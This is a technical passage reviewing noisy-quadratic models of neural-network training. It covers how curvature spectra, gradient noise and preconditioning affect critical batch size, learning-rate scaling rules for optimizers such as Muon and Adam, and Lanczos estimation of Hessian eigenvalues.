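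### The curvature-to-noise ratio

Dang and colleagues trace such reversals to differences between directions in one quantity, the curvature-to-noise ratio

h_i²/c_i.

The ratio's inverse is the error variance of the single-example estimates behind the information bound, so the ratio measures how precisely one example locates the minimum. A ratio of 100 gives a typical error of 0.1. If the ratio is 0.01, the typical error is 10, and reducing it to 0.1 requires averaging over 10,000 examples.

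A batch of B examples multiplies the precision by B in every direction. Gradients are therefore reliable even at small batch sizes in directions with a high ratio, but stay noisy in directions with a low ratio until the batch is very large. In the 1/i example, c_i = h_i, so the ratio equals the curvature and falls from 1 in the steepest direction to 1/10,000 in the flattest.

### SGD against Newton's method

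Newton's method divides the gradient in each direction by its curvature, which is preconditioning with p = 1. Dang and colleagues compared it with SGD for a fixed budget of N examples. They proved that, for every large enough N, there is a two-dimensional quadratic on which tuned SGD does better at B = 1 and tuned Newton's method does better at B = N. The result holds with or without momentum.

The quadratic has a flat, noisy direction with curvature 1/(N+1) and noise variance 1/(4N), and a sharp direction with curvature 1 and no noise. The mean squared starting distance from the minimum is 1 in both directions, so the starting loss is 1/2 in the sharp direction but only about 1/(2N) in the flat one.

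At B = 1, each optimizer takes N steps:

- **SGD:** With η = 1, the first step removes all the error in the sharp direction. In the flat direction, each step covers only a fraction 1/(N+1) of the distance, so about 37% of the distance, and 14% of the starting loss, remains at the end. This leaves a loss of 0.068/N, and noise adds 0.054/N, for a total of about 0.122/N.
- **Newton's method:** Both directions progress at the same rate. Removing the large loss in the sharp direction therefore also means covering nearly all the distance in the flat one. A single example locates the flat minimum with an error variance of about N/4. Even a perfect average over all N examples leaves a variance of 1/4, which gives a loss of about 0.125/N. For large N, no learning rate or momentum coefficient does noticeably better.

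The gap between 0.122/N and 0.125/N is enough for the proof, but the tuned methods differ by more, because 0.125/N is only a lower limit for Newton's method. With N = 1,000, no momentum and the best fixed learning rate for each method, the exact loss formula gives about 0.11/N for SGD and 0.33/N for Newton's method.

At B = N, training consists of one step. Newton's method with η = 1 jumps to its estimate of the minimum in both directions and ends with a loss of about 0.125/N. SGD has to keep η close to 1 to avoid overshooting in the sharp direction, so it hardly moves in the flat one. Nearly all of the flat direction's starting loss remains, about 0.5/N, which is four times the loss of Newton's method. Momentum cannot help because there are no earlier gradients to carry forward.

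The limit of 0.125/N is the information bound for unbiased estimates, 1/(2N) times the sum of c_i/h_i. SGD gets below it at B = 1 by stopping short of the minimum in the flat direction, which leaves some initialization error but avoids a larger error from noise.

### The same reversal in the 1/i example

The 1/i example also shows a reversal if the budget is small. With 1,000 examples, no momentum and the best fixed learning rate in each case, the loss formulas give these final losses, from a starting loss of 4.89:

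| Optimizer | B = 1 | B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1.70 | 3.77 |
| Newton's method | 2.52 | 2.47 |

Learning a direction fully from N examples leaves a noise loss of about 1/(2N), here 0.0005. Direction i starts with a loss of 1/(2i), so every direction beyond the thousandth starts with less loss than full learning would leave. Newton's method learns all 10,000 directions at the same rate, which adds noise loss in each. SGD at B = 1 mostly learns the steep directions, where learning removes more loss than the noise adds. At B = 1,000, SGD takes only one step and makes too little progress even in directions worth learning.

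With a million examples, the noise loss per direction falls to 0.0000005, far below the starting loss of even the flattest direction. Newton's method is then better even at B = 1, which is why it did better at every batch size in the earlier comparison with a target loss of 0.01. So whether the ranking reverses depends on the length of training as well as the curvatures and noise.

Dang and colleagues also found reversals in simulations of other optimizers. In linear and logistic regression with a matrix of parameters and high noise, the best optimizer changed from Muon at small batch sizes to a version of Shampoo at large ones.

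None of this predicts that Shampoo will overtake SOAP on a language model. The theorem concerns an exact Newton's method, whereas SOAP and Shampoo build their preconditioners from noisy gradients, so their preconditioners change with the batch size. The theorem gives one mechanism that can reverse a ranking, but the language-model losses alone cannot show whether that mechanism is responsible.

### Why one learning-rate rule does not fit every direction

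Differences in the curvature-to-noise ratio also affect how the learning rate should change with batch size. For plain SGD at small batch sizes, scaling the learning rate in proportion to batch size suits every direction. Dang and colleagues show that this rule does not suit every direction when the optimizer normalizes the gradient.

Their main example is SignSGD with momentum, which keeps an average m of recent gradients and moves each parameter by η against the sign of m. It is a simple stand-in for Muon, whose update to a matrix with a single entry is just a sign. The average gives weight 1 − μ to each new gradient, so m has the same scale as the gradient. At a fixed distance θ from the minimum, with Gaussian noise, m has mean hθ and variance (1−μ)c/((1+μ)B). Its expected sign is

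E[sign(m)] = erf( hθ √( (1+μ)B / (2(1−μ)c) ) ),

where erf, the error function, grows in proportion to its argument when that is small and levels off at 1 when it is large.

Suppose h = θ = 1 and μ = 0. With c = 100, the ratio is 0.01, and the expected sign is 0.08 at B = 1 and 0.16 at B = 4. Quadrupling the batch doubles the average progress per step but leaves a quarter as many steps for the same number of examples. To make the same progress over those examples, η has to double, which is the square-root rule. With c = 0.01, the ratio is 100 and the sign is almost always correct at either batch size. A larger batch adds almost nothing to the progress per step, so η has to quadruple, which is the linear rule.

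Dang and colleagues tested this argument by tuning the learning rate η on a one-direction quadratic with 4,096 examples, μ = 0.9 and batch sizes B from 1 to 256. The tuned learning rate grew as a power of B, and the table gives the exponent.

| Curvature-to-noise ratio | Predicted exponent | Exponent after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The prediction is too high at the larger ratios because it holds θ at its starting value. A real run spends much of its time near the minimum, where the gradient is small and its sign is less reliable.

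Similarly, Adam's exponent rose from 0.47 to 0.94 as the ratio went from 0.01 to 100, whereas the exponent for plain SGD stayed between 0.96 and 0.99. A network has directions with many different ratios but usually only a few learning rates, so a single exponent is a compromise between those directions.

### Two derivations for the same optimizer

Most published scaling rules are derived in one of two ways. Some are meant to preserve a property of training when the batch size changes, often by matching a stochastic differential equation (SDE), as in the continuous-time argument for SGD's linear rule. Others use the learning rate that minimizes an upper bound on the error after a fixed number of examples.

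Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) used an SDE to derive the square-root rule for Adam in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*. The rule also follows from the simplified version of Adam on which Seesaw is based, whose effective learning rate is proportional to η√B when noise dominates. The linear rule for SGD requires that rate to grow in proportion to B, so η must grow as √B. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) derives the same exponent by keeping the long-run loss constant, also assuming that noise dominates. *Time Transfer* (2024), however, describes a version of the rule in which the best learning rate peaks at some batch size and then falls as 1/√B.

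Dang and colleagues derived a rule for Muon by each method, and the two rules differ. To match the SDE when the batch grows k-fold, they raise μ to the power k, so that the momentum average covers the same number of examples. The average is then about as noisy as before, and each step makes about the same progress per unit of learning rate. There are k times fewer steps, so η has to grow k-fold. The expected-sign formula gives the same result, because B/(1−μ) stays roughly constant.

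The second derivation keeps μ and the weight decay fixed. The part of the error bound that depends on the learning rate has the form

K_1 B/(Nη) + K_2 η,

where K_1 and K_2 are constants. The first term reflects the starting error, which the optimizer has only N/B steps to remove, and the second is the cost of long steps on a curved loss. The sum is smallest at η = √(K_1 B/(K_2 N)), which gives a square-root rule. Gradient noise adds to the bound but does not affect the best η. The exponent therefore matches Adam's for a different reason, and one rule may fail where the other works.

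### Testing hundreds of rules

Dang and colleagues then searched for a practical rule, using Muon for the weight matrices and AdamW for the other parameters. Each candidate rule specified whether to keep each learning rate and weight decay fixed or scale it with √B or B. It also specified whether to keep each momentum or averaging coefficient fixed or adjust it to cover the same amount of data. This gave 216 rules for the language model and 648 for an image classifier, which they trained in a single pass over the large CIFAR-5M dataset.

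Starting from settings tuned at a batch size of 128K tokens, the best single rule for the language model kept the learning rates fixed and scaled the matrices' weight decay in proportion to B, which agrees with a rule Bergsma and colleagues had proposed. At 2M tokens, it gave a loss of 3.380. Also scaling the matrix learning rate raised the loss to 3.464 with the square-root rule and 3.665 with the linear rule. From 1M tokens on, both theoretical rules for Muon did worse than leaving all the settings unchanged. The best rule varied with batch size even in this one setup, since square-root scaling of the learning rates did best at 256K and 512K.

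On the image classifier, the best single rule scaled the learning rates with √B and left the weight decay unchanged. At batch sizes above the reference, its loss stayed within 0.006 of the loss after full retuning. It is uncertain which rule is best, because the search used one random seed and repeated runs differed by up to 0.0064, more than the average gap between the first- and seventieth-ranked rules. But all seventy of the best rules raised the matrix learning rate as the batch size grew, so the disagreement with the language-model results at 1M and 2M is unlikely to be due to the choice of seed.

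Dang and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the image classifier was much closer to convergence. They did not measure curvature-to-noise ratios in either network, so the sweep shows that the best rule depends on the setting, but not that these ratios are the cause. In both settings, the best rules left the momentum coefficients of Muon and AdamW unchanged. Adjusting Muon's coefficient to follow the SDE rule raised the language model's loss at 2M from 3.380 to 3.582.

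### Where the penalty arises

Dang and colleagues also looked for the directions responsible when a larger batch makes a language model worse. They took checkpoints from a Muon run with batches of 128K tokens and trained several branches from each for another 134 million tokens, about 8% of the whole run. Within a branch, two copies of Muon received the same gradients. The small-batch copy computed an update from every gradient. The large-batch copy averaged 16 gradients, equivalent to a batch of 2M tokens, and took one step with four times the learning rate, following the square-root rule.

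Each branch applied the small-batch updates in some directions and the large-batch updates in all others. For some branches, Dang and colleagues computed the Gauss-Newton matrix, adjusted it for Muon's rescaling of the gradient, and took the 768 directions of highest curvature, roughly 0.001% of the about 85 million directions in the weight matrices. For comparison, other branches used 768 random directions. The table gives the loss penalty, which is the validation loss at the end of a branch minus that of a branch with small-batch updates in every direction.

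| Starting step (of 13,000) | Large batch in all directions | Small batch in 768 sharpest | Small batch in 768 random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.069 | 0.042 | 0.070 |
| 5,000 | 0.029 | 0.012 | 0.029 |
| 9,000 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| 12,000 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

For branches starting between steps 1,000 and 9,000, keeping small-batch updates in the 768 sharpest directions removed 35 to 59.5% of the penalty. Keeping them in random directions instead changed it by at most 3%. The exact percentages are uncertain, because Dang and colleagues ran one branch twice with batches of 512K and got penalties of 0.0189 and 0.0135. But keeping small-batch updates in the sharpest directions reduced the penalty at all nine checkpoints in this range, so the effect itself is unlikely to be noise.

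The effect vanished late in training. At steps 11,000 and 12,000, when the learning rate was close to zero, a penalty of 0.013 to 0.014 remained whichever directions kept their small-batch updates. Dang and colleagues suggest that this may be because they ignored gradient noise when choosing the directions. A direction with high curvature can also be very noisy, so its curvature-to-noise ratio may not be high. The experiment therefore links the penalty to curvature but does not test the ratio directly.

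The size of the penalty also depends on the learning-rate rule. These branches used the square-root rule, although the sweep had favoured leaving the learning rate unchanged at 2M tokens. A better rule might have made the penalty smaller or spread it differently across directions. The branches were also short, and a loss gap soon after a change of batch size may not last to the end of training.

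## Which predictions depend on the curvature spectrum?

Most of the step counts so far come from one curvature spectrum, h_i = 1/i with 10,000 directions. With other spectra, some of the model's conclusions reverse and others do not change. The results for power-law spectra are derived from the loss formula for SGD and checked against exact sums over all the directions.

### Equal curvatures

If every direction has the same curvature h, one step with η = 1/h removes all the initialization error, as in the one-direction problem. SGD with a large enough batch therefore reaches any target loss in a single step.

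When every direction has the same curvature, momentum gives no advantage because no flat direction converges more slowly than the others. Preconditioning doesn't help either, because H^p multiplies every gradient by the same number, which is equivalent to changing η.

If all the curvatures in the 1/i example are made equal, while its 10,000 directions, its starting loss of 4.89 and c_i = h_i stay the same, plain SGD has exactly the same expected loss as full preconditioning (p = 1) in the original example. It therefore takes the same number of steps at every batch size. Averaging and learning-rate decay can still help with small batches, where plain SGD needs more than twice as many examples as the information bound.

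### How the flat tail slows training

When the curvatures differ, the steepest direction limits the learning rate η, and the flat directions determine how long large-batch training takes. Their effect depends on how flat they are and how much of the starting loss they account for. The exponent a sets the curvatures, h_i = i^(−a), and the exponent b sets direction i's share of the starting loss, which is proportional to i^(−b).

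Without noise and for small ηh_i, direction i keeps a fraction e^(−2ηth_i) of its loss after t steps. Training has therefore learned roughly the first k directions, where

k = (2ηt)^(1/a).

The initialization error is about the loss in the remaining directions, the sum of i^(−b) from k to d. This sum behaves in three ways:

- **b above 1:** The sum is close to k^(1−b)/(b−1) as long as k is much smaller than d. The error falls as a power of time, t^(−(b−1)/a), and the number of directions does not matter.
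- **b = 1:** The sum is close to ln(d/k), so the error falls logarithmically. Reducing it to a fraction ε of its starting value requires 2ηt to be about d^(a(1−ε)).
- **b below 1:** The flattest directions hold most of the loss. The error stays near its starting value until k is comparable to d, which happens when 2ηt is comparable to d^a.

In all three cases, no new directions are left to learn once 2ηt reaches about d^a. After that, the flattest direction dominates the error, which falls exponentially. *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) describes the same switch from power-law to exponential decay, at a time that depends on the number of dimensions. Meterez and colleagues describe problems with b below 1 as behaving like finite-dimensional ones, with a critical time of d^a.

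The table gives exact step counts for a = 1 and η = 1 without noise.

| Source exponent b | Halve the loss, d = 10,000 | Halve the loss, d = 1 million | Remove 90%, d = 10,000 | Remove 90%, d = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 21 | 211 | 1,360 | 77,200 |
| 0.5 | 620 | 61,300 | 4,660 | 464,000 |

Increasing the number of directions a hundredfold doesn't change the number of steps needed at b = 2, but multiplies it by about 100 at b = 0.5. At b = 1, the derivation predicts an increase by a factor of 10 for halving the loss and 63 for removing 90% of it. The exact factors are 10 and 57.

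The error also decays as the derivation predicts. If direction i starts with a loss of i^(−2), the predicted error after t steps is 1/(2t). With 10,000 directions, the exact error is 0.0098 after 50 steps, compared with a predicted 0.01, and 0.00090 after 500 steps, compared with 0.001. After 5,000 steps, the exact error is 0.000037, well below the predicted 0.0001, because 2ηt has reached d^a and the exponential phase has begun.

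Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, proved these three behaviours for the case a = b. Their model predicts each word from the previous one, and its curvatures equal the word frequencies. In ordinary text, the k-th most common word appears with frequency roughly proportional to 1/k, so a = b = 1. They call this the worst case for gradient descent because the number of steps needed to reach a fixed relative error grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size d. The number of steps grows only as d^a when a is below 1, and does not grow with d when a is above 1. On real web text, the number of steps grew with the vocabulary as predicted.

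The same formulas apply to preconditioning by H^p, which changes the curvature exponent from a to a(1−p) and leaves b unchanged, so the time limit falls from d^a to d^(a(1−p)). In the 1/i example, p = ½ lowers the limit from 10,000 to 100. The number of noiseless steps falls similarly, from 6,700 to about 80.

Spectra that help gradient descent may not help other optimizers. Kunstner and Bach also analyzed sign descent, a noiseless stand-in for Adam that moves every parameter by the same amount. At a = 1, sign descent needs about √d steps, far fewer than gradient descent needs to reach an accurate solution. When a is above 1, sign descent still needs about √d steps, but the number gradient descent needs no longer depends on d. Which is faster therefore depends on the exponent, even without noise.

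### Where the 2019 choice lies

Zhang and colleagues used h_i = 1/i and starting distances with variance 1, so direction i starts with a loss proportional to 1/i. This gives a = b = 1, the boundary case where the decay is logarithmic.

The target loss of 0.01 is 0.2% of the starting loss, so a noiseless run has to pass through the logarithmic phase and into the exponential one to reach it. This takes about 0.67d steps, which is 6,700 for 10,000 directions and 67,000 for 100,000. The large-batch step count therefore depends mostly on the choice of d. Zhang and colleagues chose 10,000 because it roughly matched the condition number of K-FAC's curvature approximation for ResNet8, and they found the same qualitative behaviour over a wide range of d.

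Much of the later theory assumes larger exponents. *Fast Catch-Up, Late Switching* (2026), for example, assumes that a and b are both above 1 and calls these conditions standard. With b above 1, a model can have infinitely many directions and still start with a finite loss. However, Meterez and colleagues measured an a of about 0.96 and a b of 0.1 to 0.2 for the Gauss-Newton matrix of a language model. If those values are typical, formulas that require b above 1 do not apply to a local quadratic approximation of such a network.

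### What sets the critical batch size

The steady-state formula gives a simple estimate of SGD's critical batch size. For small η, the total steady-state risk is η/(4B) times Σ c_i. A tuned small-batch run lets noise supply some fraction f of the target loss, so

η = 4f × target × B / (Σ c_i).

This rate grows with B until it meets the stability limit, 2/h_1. The two are equal at B = (Σ c_i)/(2f × h_1 × target). Since 2f is usually not far from 1, the critical batch size is of order

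(Σ c_i) / (h_1 × target loss).

For the 1/i example, the estimate is 9.79/0.01, or about 980. The limiting lines cross at about 900.

With full preconditioning, the total risk is η/(4B) times Σ c_i/h_i, and the limit on η is 2 whatever the curvatures are. The estimate becomes (Σ c_i/h_i)/target, which is d/target when c_i = h_i. The number of directions, d, thus replaces the ratio of the trace Σ h_i to the top curvature h_1, often called the effective rank. That ratio is 9.8 in the 1/i example, so the estimate for full preconditioning is about a thousand times larger than for plain SGD.

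The next table tests the SGD estimate on four spectra. Each problem has 10,000 directions, c_i = h_i, starting distances with variance 1 (so b = a) and a target loss of 0.01. "Small-batch steps" are measured at the best fixed learning rate. The measured critical size is again the batch size at which the small-batch line crosses the noiseless minimum.

| a = b | Σ h_i | Estimated critical size | Measured critical size | Noiseless steps | Small-batch steps, SGD | Small-batch steps, p = 1 |
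|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 million | 2.1 million | 1 | 2.1 million/B | 2.1 million/B |
| 0.5 | 199 | 19,900 | 14,000 | 180 | 2.5 million/B | 1.6 million/B |
| 1 | 9.8 | 980 | 900 | 6,700 | 6.0 million/B | 1.2 million/B |
| 2 | 1.6 | 160 | 540 | 490 | 0.27 million/B | 0.93 million/B |

The estimate has the right order of magnitude throughout, although the critical size varies by a factor of nearly 4,000. It is least accurate at a = 2, where the initialization error falls only as the inverse square root of time. In the best run there, noise accounts for only a third of the target loss, so f is small and the true critical size is larger than the estimate.

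The condition number is a poor predictor of how many steps noiseless gradient descent needs. At a = 2 it is 100 million, yet gradient descent reaches the target in about 490 steps, because the flattest directions hold almost no loss. At a = 1 the condition number is only 10,000, but training takes 6,700 steps. A slightly steeper spectrum can take even longer to reach such a strict target, about 20,000 steps with a = b = 1.2.

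At small batch sizes, preconditioning can reduce or increase the number of examples needed, depending on a. It saves nothing at a = 0, but cuts the number by a third at a = 0.5 and by four fifths at a = 1. At a = 2, full preconditioning needs three and a half times as many examples as plain SGD. As in the short runs on the 1/i spectrum, SGD needs fewer examples there because it learns mostly the steep directions. It learns only about the 66 steepest, which account for nearly all the loss, and uses even fewer examples than the information bound for unbiased estimates.

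At a = 2, full preconditioning still needs fewer steps than SGD once the batch is large. With B = 10,000, it takes about 90 steps, while SGD takes at least 490. The reversal that Dang and colleagues proved for a special two-dimensional problem therefore also occurs on an ordinary power-law spectrum. The 1/i spectrum shows no reversal at the same target loss.

The spectrum also determines whether a model with more directions can use larger batches. For c_i = h_i, the critical size depends on d through Σ i^(−a):

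- **a above 1:** The sum converges to a finite value. At a = 2 it is 1.64 for both 10,000 and a million directions.
- **a = 1:** The sum grows like ln d, from 9.8 to 14.4.
- **a below 1:** The sum grows like d^(1−a)/(1−a). At a = 0.5 it rises from 199 to 1,999.

At the same target loss, a hundredfold increase in d therefore multiplies the SGD estimate by 1, 1.5 or 10, and the full preconditioning estimate by 100 in every case. But if the target is a fixed fraction of the starting loss, the sum cancels from the SGD estimate, because the starting loss is half that sum.

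Strictly, the relevant spectrum is that of the noise. Li and Maddison give the noise variances their own exponent, c_i proportional to i^(−r), instead of tying them to the curvatures. In that version, whether the sum converges depends on r and not on a.

Optimizers that don't precondition with an exact power of the Hessian can also greatly raise the critical batch size. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) compares SGD and SignSGD at a fixed number of examples on a problem with a power-law spectrum, retuning the peak learning rate at every batch size. The critical batch size was 16 for SGD and 2,000 for SignSGD.

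### Noise that shrinks with the loss

The estimates above rely on constant noise. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Learning Curves for Stochastic Gradient Descent on Structured Features*, studied linear regression with error-free labels, in which the noise vanishes at the minimum. For Gaussian inputs, their formulas give a noise variance of roughly c_i = 2h_i × current loss, apart from a smaller term. Substituting this into the estimate for the critical batch size makes the target loss cancel:

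critical batch size ≈ 2(Σ h_i)/h_1.

In the 1/i example, twice the effective rank is about 20, far below the 900 for constant noise at a target of 0.01. The spectrum enters the same way under both kinds of noise, but larger batches become more useful at harder targets only when the noise is constant.

Two other analyses also relate the critical batch size to the effective rank. *The Power of Interpolation* (2017) derives a critical batch size of β/λ + 1 for models that can fit every example, where β is the largest curvature of any single example's loss and λ is the largest curvature of the average loss. For typical regression inputs, β/λ is of the order of the effective rank. *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron* finds that linear learning-rate scaling ends at a batch size of the same order.

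However, the answer depends on how the transition is defined. *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (2026) calculates the batch size at which the stability limit changes character, for an optimizer that rescales its own learning rate. In that model, the dividing value of a is ½ instead of 1. The largest curvature makes the main contribution above this value, and the rest of the spectrum does below it.

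When all curvatures equal 1, Bordelon and Pehlevan found that the best learning rate is B/(B + d + 1) and that each step multiplies the expected loss by 1 − B/(B + d + 1). A batch of d + 1 examples halves the loss at every step. A much smaller batch needs about d/B steps to reduce the loss by a factor of e, so the number of examples needed is proportional to d for every target function. With power-law features, they recovered the decay exponent (b−1)/a, which does not depend on d.

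They tested this exponent on images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using networks 500 units wide. They computed the curvatures and loss shares from the network's linear approximation, fitted power laws to both, and compared the predicted decay with the test loss during training. The predictions were accurate for both datasets. In deeper fully connected networks the curvatures fell more slowly from one direction to the next, and the loss fell faster during training, as the theory predicted. A convolutional network beat a fully connected one on CIFAR-10 because less of its loss lay in low-curvature directions. Networks this wide stay close to their linear approximation, which favours the theory. However, they trained on a finite dataset, whereas the formula assumes fresh examples.

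### When old noise outlasts the starting error

Velikanov, Kuznedelev and Yarotsky (2022), in *A view of mini-batch SGD via generating functions*, found a second boundary in the same kind of regression problem, at b = 2a. The boundary arises because each step adds noise to direction i with a variance proportional to h_i, and the loss multiplies that variance by h_i again. The loss from new noise therefore has shares proportional to i^(−2a), like initialization error with b = 2a, and decays as t^(−(2−1/a)).

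If b is below 2a, the original error decays more slowly than the noise from early steps and makes up most of the loss late in training. Velikanov and colleagues call this the signal-dominated phase. If b is above 2a, the noise decays more slowly and eventually makes up most of the loss, although this may take a very long time if the learning rate is low or the batch is large. From their fits, they placed MNIST and CIFAR-10 in the signal-dominated phase. For MNIST, they predicted a decay of about t^(−0.25), which matched the training of an actual network.

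These formulas hold only for a above 1. With infinitely many directions and a no greater than ½, the sum of h_i² is infinite and the loss diverges on the first step. For a above ½ and up to 1, the sum of h_i is infinite and any constant learning rate eventually makes training diverge. This range includes the 1/i spectrum, which lies at its upper boundary, a = 1. With a finite number of directions, stable learning rates exist, but the largest one shrinks as Σ h_i grows. Under constant noise, the stability limit on the learning rate is 2/h_1 for every spectrum.

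The phase also affects how much momentum helps. Velikanov and colleagues proved that, in the signal-dominated phase, adding some momentum to well-tuned SGD lowers the loss late in training. In the noise-dominated phase, momentum helps less, and a negative coefficient μ, which partly cancels earlier updates, can be better than no momentum. They confirmed this in simulations.

Their result is consistent with the prediction that momentum is useless with small batches. According to their stability bounds, momentum can raise the largest stable effective learning rate by at most a factor of about 1 + Bh_1/λ_crit. λ_crit depends on the spectrum and is close to Σ h_i when many directions contribute to that sum. The possible gain is therefore slight when B is far below the effective rank, and it grows with B.

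### When model size becomes the limit

The noisy quadratic has a minimum loss of zero no matter how few directions it contains. In a real network, having too few parameters also limits how low the loss can go. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024) added this limit to the regression model in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*. Their data have more coordinates than the model has parameters, and a random matrix mixes the coordinates into d features. SGD then trains the model on fresh examples with a constant learning rate.

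For a above 1, the loss after t steps is, up to constant factors, the sum of four terms:

- The starting error falls as t^(−(b−1)/a), as before.
- The limited model size leaves a minimum loss of d^(−(b−1)) if b is below a + 1, and of d^(−a) otherwise.
- The random mixing spreads part of the leading coordinates over many flat directions. Training removes this distortion slowly, as d^(−1) t^(−(1−1/a)), and the term only appears when b is above a + 1.
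- SGD noise falls as t^(−(2−1/a)), as in the analysis by Velikanov and colleagues.

Paquette and colleagues then asked how large a model should be for a fixed amount of computation, which they measure as steps × batch size × parameters. The answer depends on which two terms of the loss are equal at the best model size. The table lists the phases for a above 1.

| Phase | Range of b | Main limits | Best model size grows as compute to the power | Loss falls as compute to the power |
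|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | 1 to a + 1 | Model size | 1/(a+1) | −(b−1)/(a+1) |
| II | a + 1 to 2a | Distorted features | (b−a)/b | −(b−1)/b |
| III | above 2a | SGD noise, distorted features | 1/2 | −(2a−1)/(2a) |

In phases Ia and II, exact gradients would give the same exponents as SGD, so an optimizer that only suppresses noise could at most improve the constants. In phase III, noise slows training until the distortion dominates the loss, and Paquette and colleagues suggest that another algorithm might change the exponents. The benefit of reducing noise therefore depends on how steeply the loss shares fall relative to the curvatures.

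For a between ½ and 1, model size is the limiting factor when b is between 1 and a + 1, and noise matters when b is above a + 1. When b is below 1, the loss does not follow a power law. The 2019 choice, a = b = 1, is where the boundaries a = 1 and b = 1 meet, and the theorem excludes such boundaries. Small changes to either exponent around this point lead to different formulas.

Simulations agreed well with the theory. On the boundary between phases II and III, the fitted exponent for the loss was 0.648, compared with a predicted 0.643. But the exponents can take a long time to settle, especially near a boundary, and they were still changing with a full day of computation on an A100 graphics processor. Paquette and colleagues see this as a warning about scaling laws fitted to experiments, since a measured exponent may describe only the range of sizes tested.

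### Robust and fragile predictions

The table sorts the model's main predictions by whether they survive a change of spectrum. It assumes constant noise and tuned hyperparameters.

| Prediction | Does it survive? | Effect of the spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Small batches scale perfectly, and SGD's best learning rate is proportional to B | Yes | Sets the batch size where this ends |
| Momentum saves no examples at small batch sizes | Yes | None while the learning rate is low |
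| Averaging and decay lose their value as noise becomes negligible | Yes | Sets how much they save with small batches |
| Harder targets raise SGD's critical batch size | Yes | Sets its size through (Σ c_i)/h_1 |
| Momentum saves many steps at large batch sizes | No | No saving with equal curvatures |
| Preconditioning raises the critical batch size | No | No change with equal curvatures; about a thousandfold for 1/i |
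| Preconditioning saves examples at small batch sizes | No | Fivefold saving at a = b = 1, but a loss at a = b = 2 |
| Large-batch training takes thousands of steps | No | From 1 step to about 20,000 in the examples with 10,000 directions; up to hundreds of thousands with a million |
| More directions raise SGD's critical batch size at a fixed target loss | No | With c_i = h_i, no growth for a above 1, logarithmic at 1, a power of d below 1 |
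| The initialization error falls as a power of time | No | Requires b above 1 and 2ηt well below d^a |
| The best learning rate for the next step is a poor long-run choice | No | Harmless for plain SGD if curvatures and noise variances are equal |

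## What do the curvature spectra of real networks look like?

Many of the model's predictions depend on how fast the curvatures fall from the most sharply curved direction to the flattest. This is difficult to measure in a real network because the Hessian is so large. For a network with 168 million parameters, it has about 28 quadrillion entries and would take more than 100 petabytes to store.

### Finding eigenvalues without storing the matrix

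A computer can multiply the Hessian by a vector v without knowing its entries. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v, so two gradients are enough to estimate it:

Hv ≈ [gradient at (θ + εv) − gradient at (θ − εv)] / (2ε).

*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) applied this formula to language models with up to 120 billion parameters. The results depend on the step size ε. On a 160-million-parameter model, a few large eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest when ε was between 0.0001 and 0.001. At 0.00001 or 0.01, rounding or approximation errors hid them and the spectrum looked like that of a random matrix. Differentiating the gradient computation itself avoids ε but needs more memory.

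The Lanczos method turns such products into estimates of the eigenvalues. It starts from a vector of length 1 and multiplies it by H. It then removes the part of the result that lies along earlier vectors, rescales what is left to length 1, and repeats. After m steps, these vectors reduce H to an m × m matrix, which is small enough that its eigenvalues can be computed directly. These eigenvalues, called Ritz values, are the estimates, and each has a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.

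Suppose H has eigenvalues 9 and 1, and the starting vector has equal components along both eigenvectors. After one step the only Ritz value is 5, the average curvature. After two steps the Ritz values are 9 and 1, each with weight ½.

In a large network, m is far smaller than the number of directions d, so most Ritz values represent a group of eigenvalues. A random starting vector has components of similar size along all the eigenvectors, so a Ritz value's weight multiplied by d estimates how many eigenvalues its group contains. Adding these counts from the largest Ritz value downwards gives the approximate position i of each curvature in the spectrum. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) describes this procedure, called stochastic Lanczos quadrature, and averages the results over a few random starting vectors.

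### Why depth limits the view of the tail

The depth of the probe is its number of steps, m. As a rule of thumb, Meterez and colleagues expect accurate estimates for eigenvalues down to about h_1/m², because m products yield only polynomials in H of limited degree. Near the end of an interval, a polynomial of degree m cannot separate points much closer together than 1/m² of the interval's length. On a 1/i spectrum, a probe of depth 10 would therefore resolve about the first 100 directions, and one of depth 1,200 about the first 1.4 million.

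Deep probes also suffer from rounding errors. In exact arithmetic, correcting each new vector against the previous two makes it perpendicular to all the earlier ones. In practice, the vectors gradually stop being perpendicular, and the method then produces "ghosts", repeated copies of eigenvalues it has already found. In *HessFormer*, Granziol (2025) found several ghosts after 25 steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and recommended fewer than 20 steps. The fix is to store every vector and remove the overlaps explicitly. For a depth of 1,200 on a model with 168 million parameters, Meterez and colleagues needed about 750 gigabytes of memory to do this, spread over 16 graphics processors.

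### A bulk and a few outliers

Researchers first measured curvature spectra on networks small enough for exact calculation. Sagun, Bottou and LeCun published such spectra in 2016, with most eigenvalues in a bulk close to zero and a few much larger outliers. Papyan in 2018, and then *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, applied the Lanczos method to larger image classifiers. According to Meterez and colleagues' account of this work, there were roughly as many outliers as classes, so a network that sorts images into ten classes would have about ten outliers.

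This description does not specify how quickly the curvatures fall within the bulk. A power law can look much the same on an ordinary histogram. For example, in the 1/i spectrum with 10,000 directions, only 10 curvatures are 0.1 or larger, while 9,900 are below 0.01. The rate of decay matters because the curvatures inside the bulk determine how long large-batch training takes.

### The evidence for 1/i in 2019

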